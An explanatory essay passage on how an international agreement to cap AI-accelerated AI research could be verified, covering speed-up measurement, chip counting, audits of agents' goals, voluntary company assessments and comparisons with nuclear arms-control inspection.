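If several companies agreed that AI must not make their research more than twice as fast, an inspector would first need a reliable way to measure the speed-up. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR could not rule out that the company was well under or well over such a limit, and it was very unsure how much of the acceleration came from AI. Chen and colleagues identify measurement good enough for governance as the most neglected part of self-improvement research. Of the 1,250 papers in their survey, only 60 deal mainly with theory, limits or safety.

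Counting chips would be easier, but it would not solve the problem. A count would not show whether the chips were serving customers, training a new model or testing an agent's ideas. Better software also lets a company do more with the same chips. If software doubled in efficiency every three months, a fixed number of chips would do 16 times as much after a year, so a limit that was strict at the start would soon be loose.

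Checking who set the goals would be even harder. An inspector would need to see the agents' instructions, the options they considered and the decisions people made. Even then, a record that an engineer approved a plan wouldn't show how carefully she had considered it. The most useful records would also contain a company's most valuable research secrets. Anthropic has already withheld such evidence from the public versions of METR's work.

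Outside assessments so far depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents used inside the companies. A company that joins voluntarily has less reason to hide a project than one that wants to secretly break a treaty it has signed.

A treaty would need a way to detect that second kind of company. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other dangerous technologies, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but these took decades to develop. A complete stop might be easier to check than a limit on speed, because inspectors could look for any large training run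 without judging how much AI had contributed to it. It would still need agreed conditions for starting and ending, and someone with the authority to decide when they had been met.
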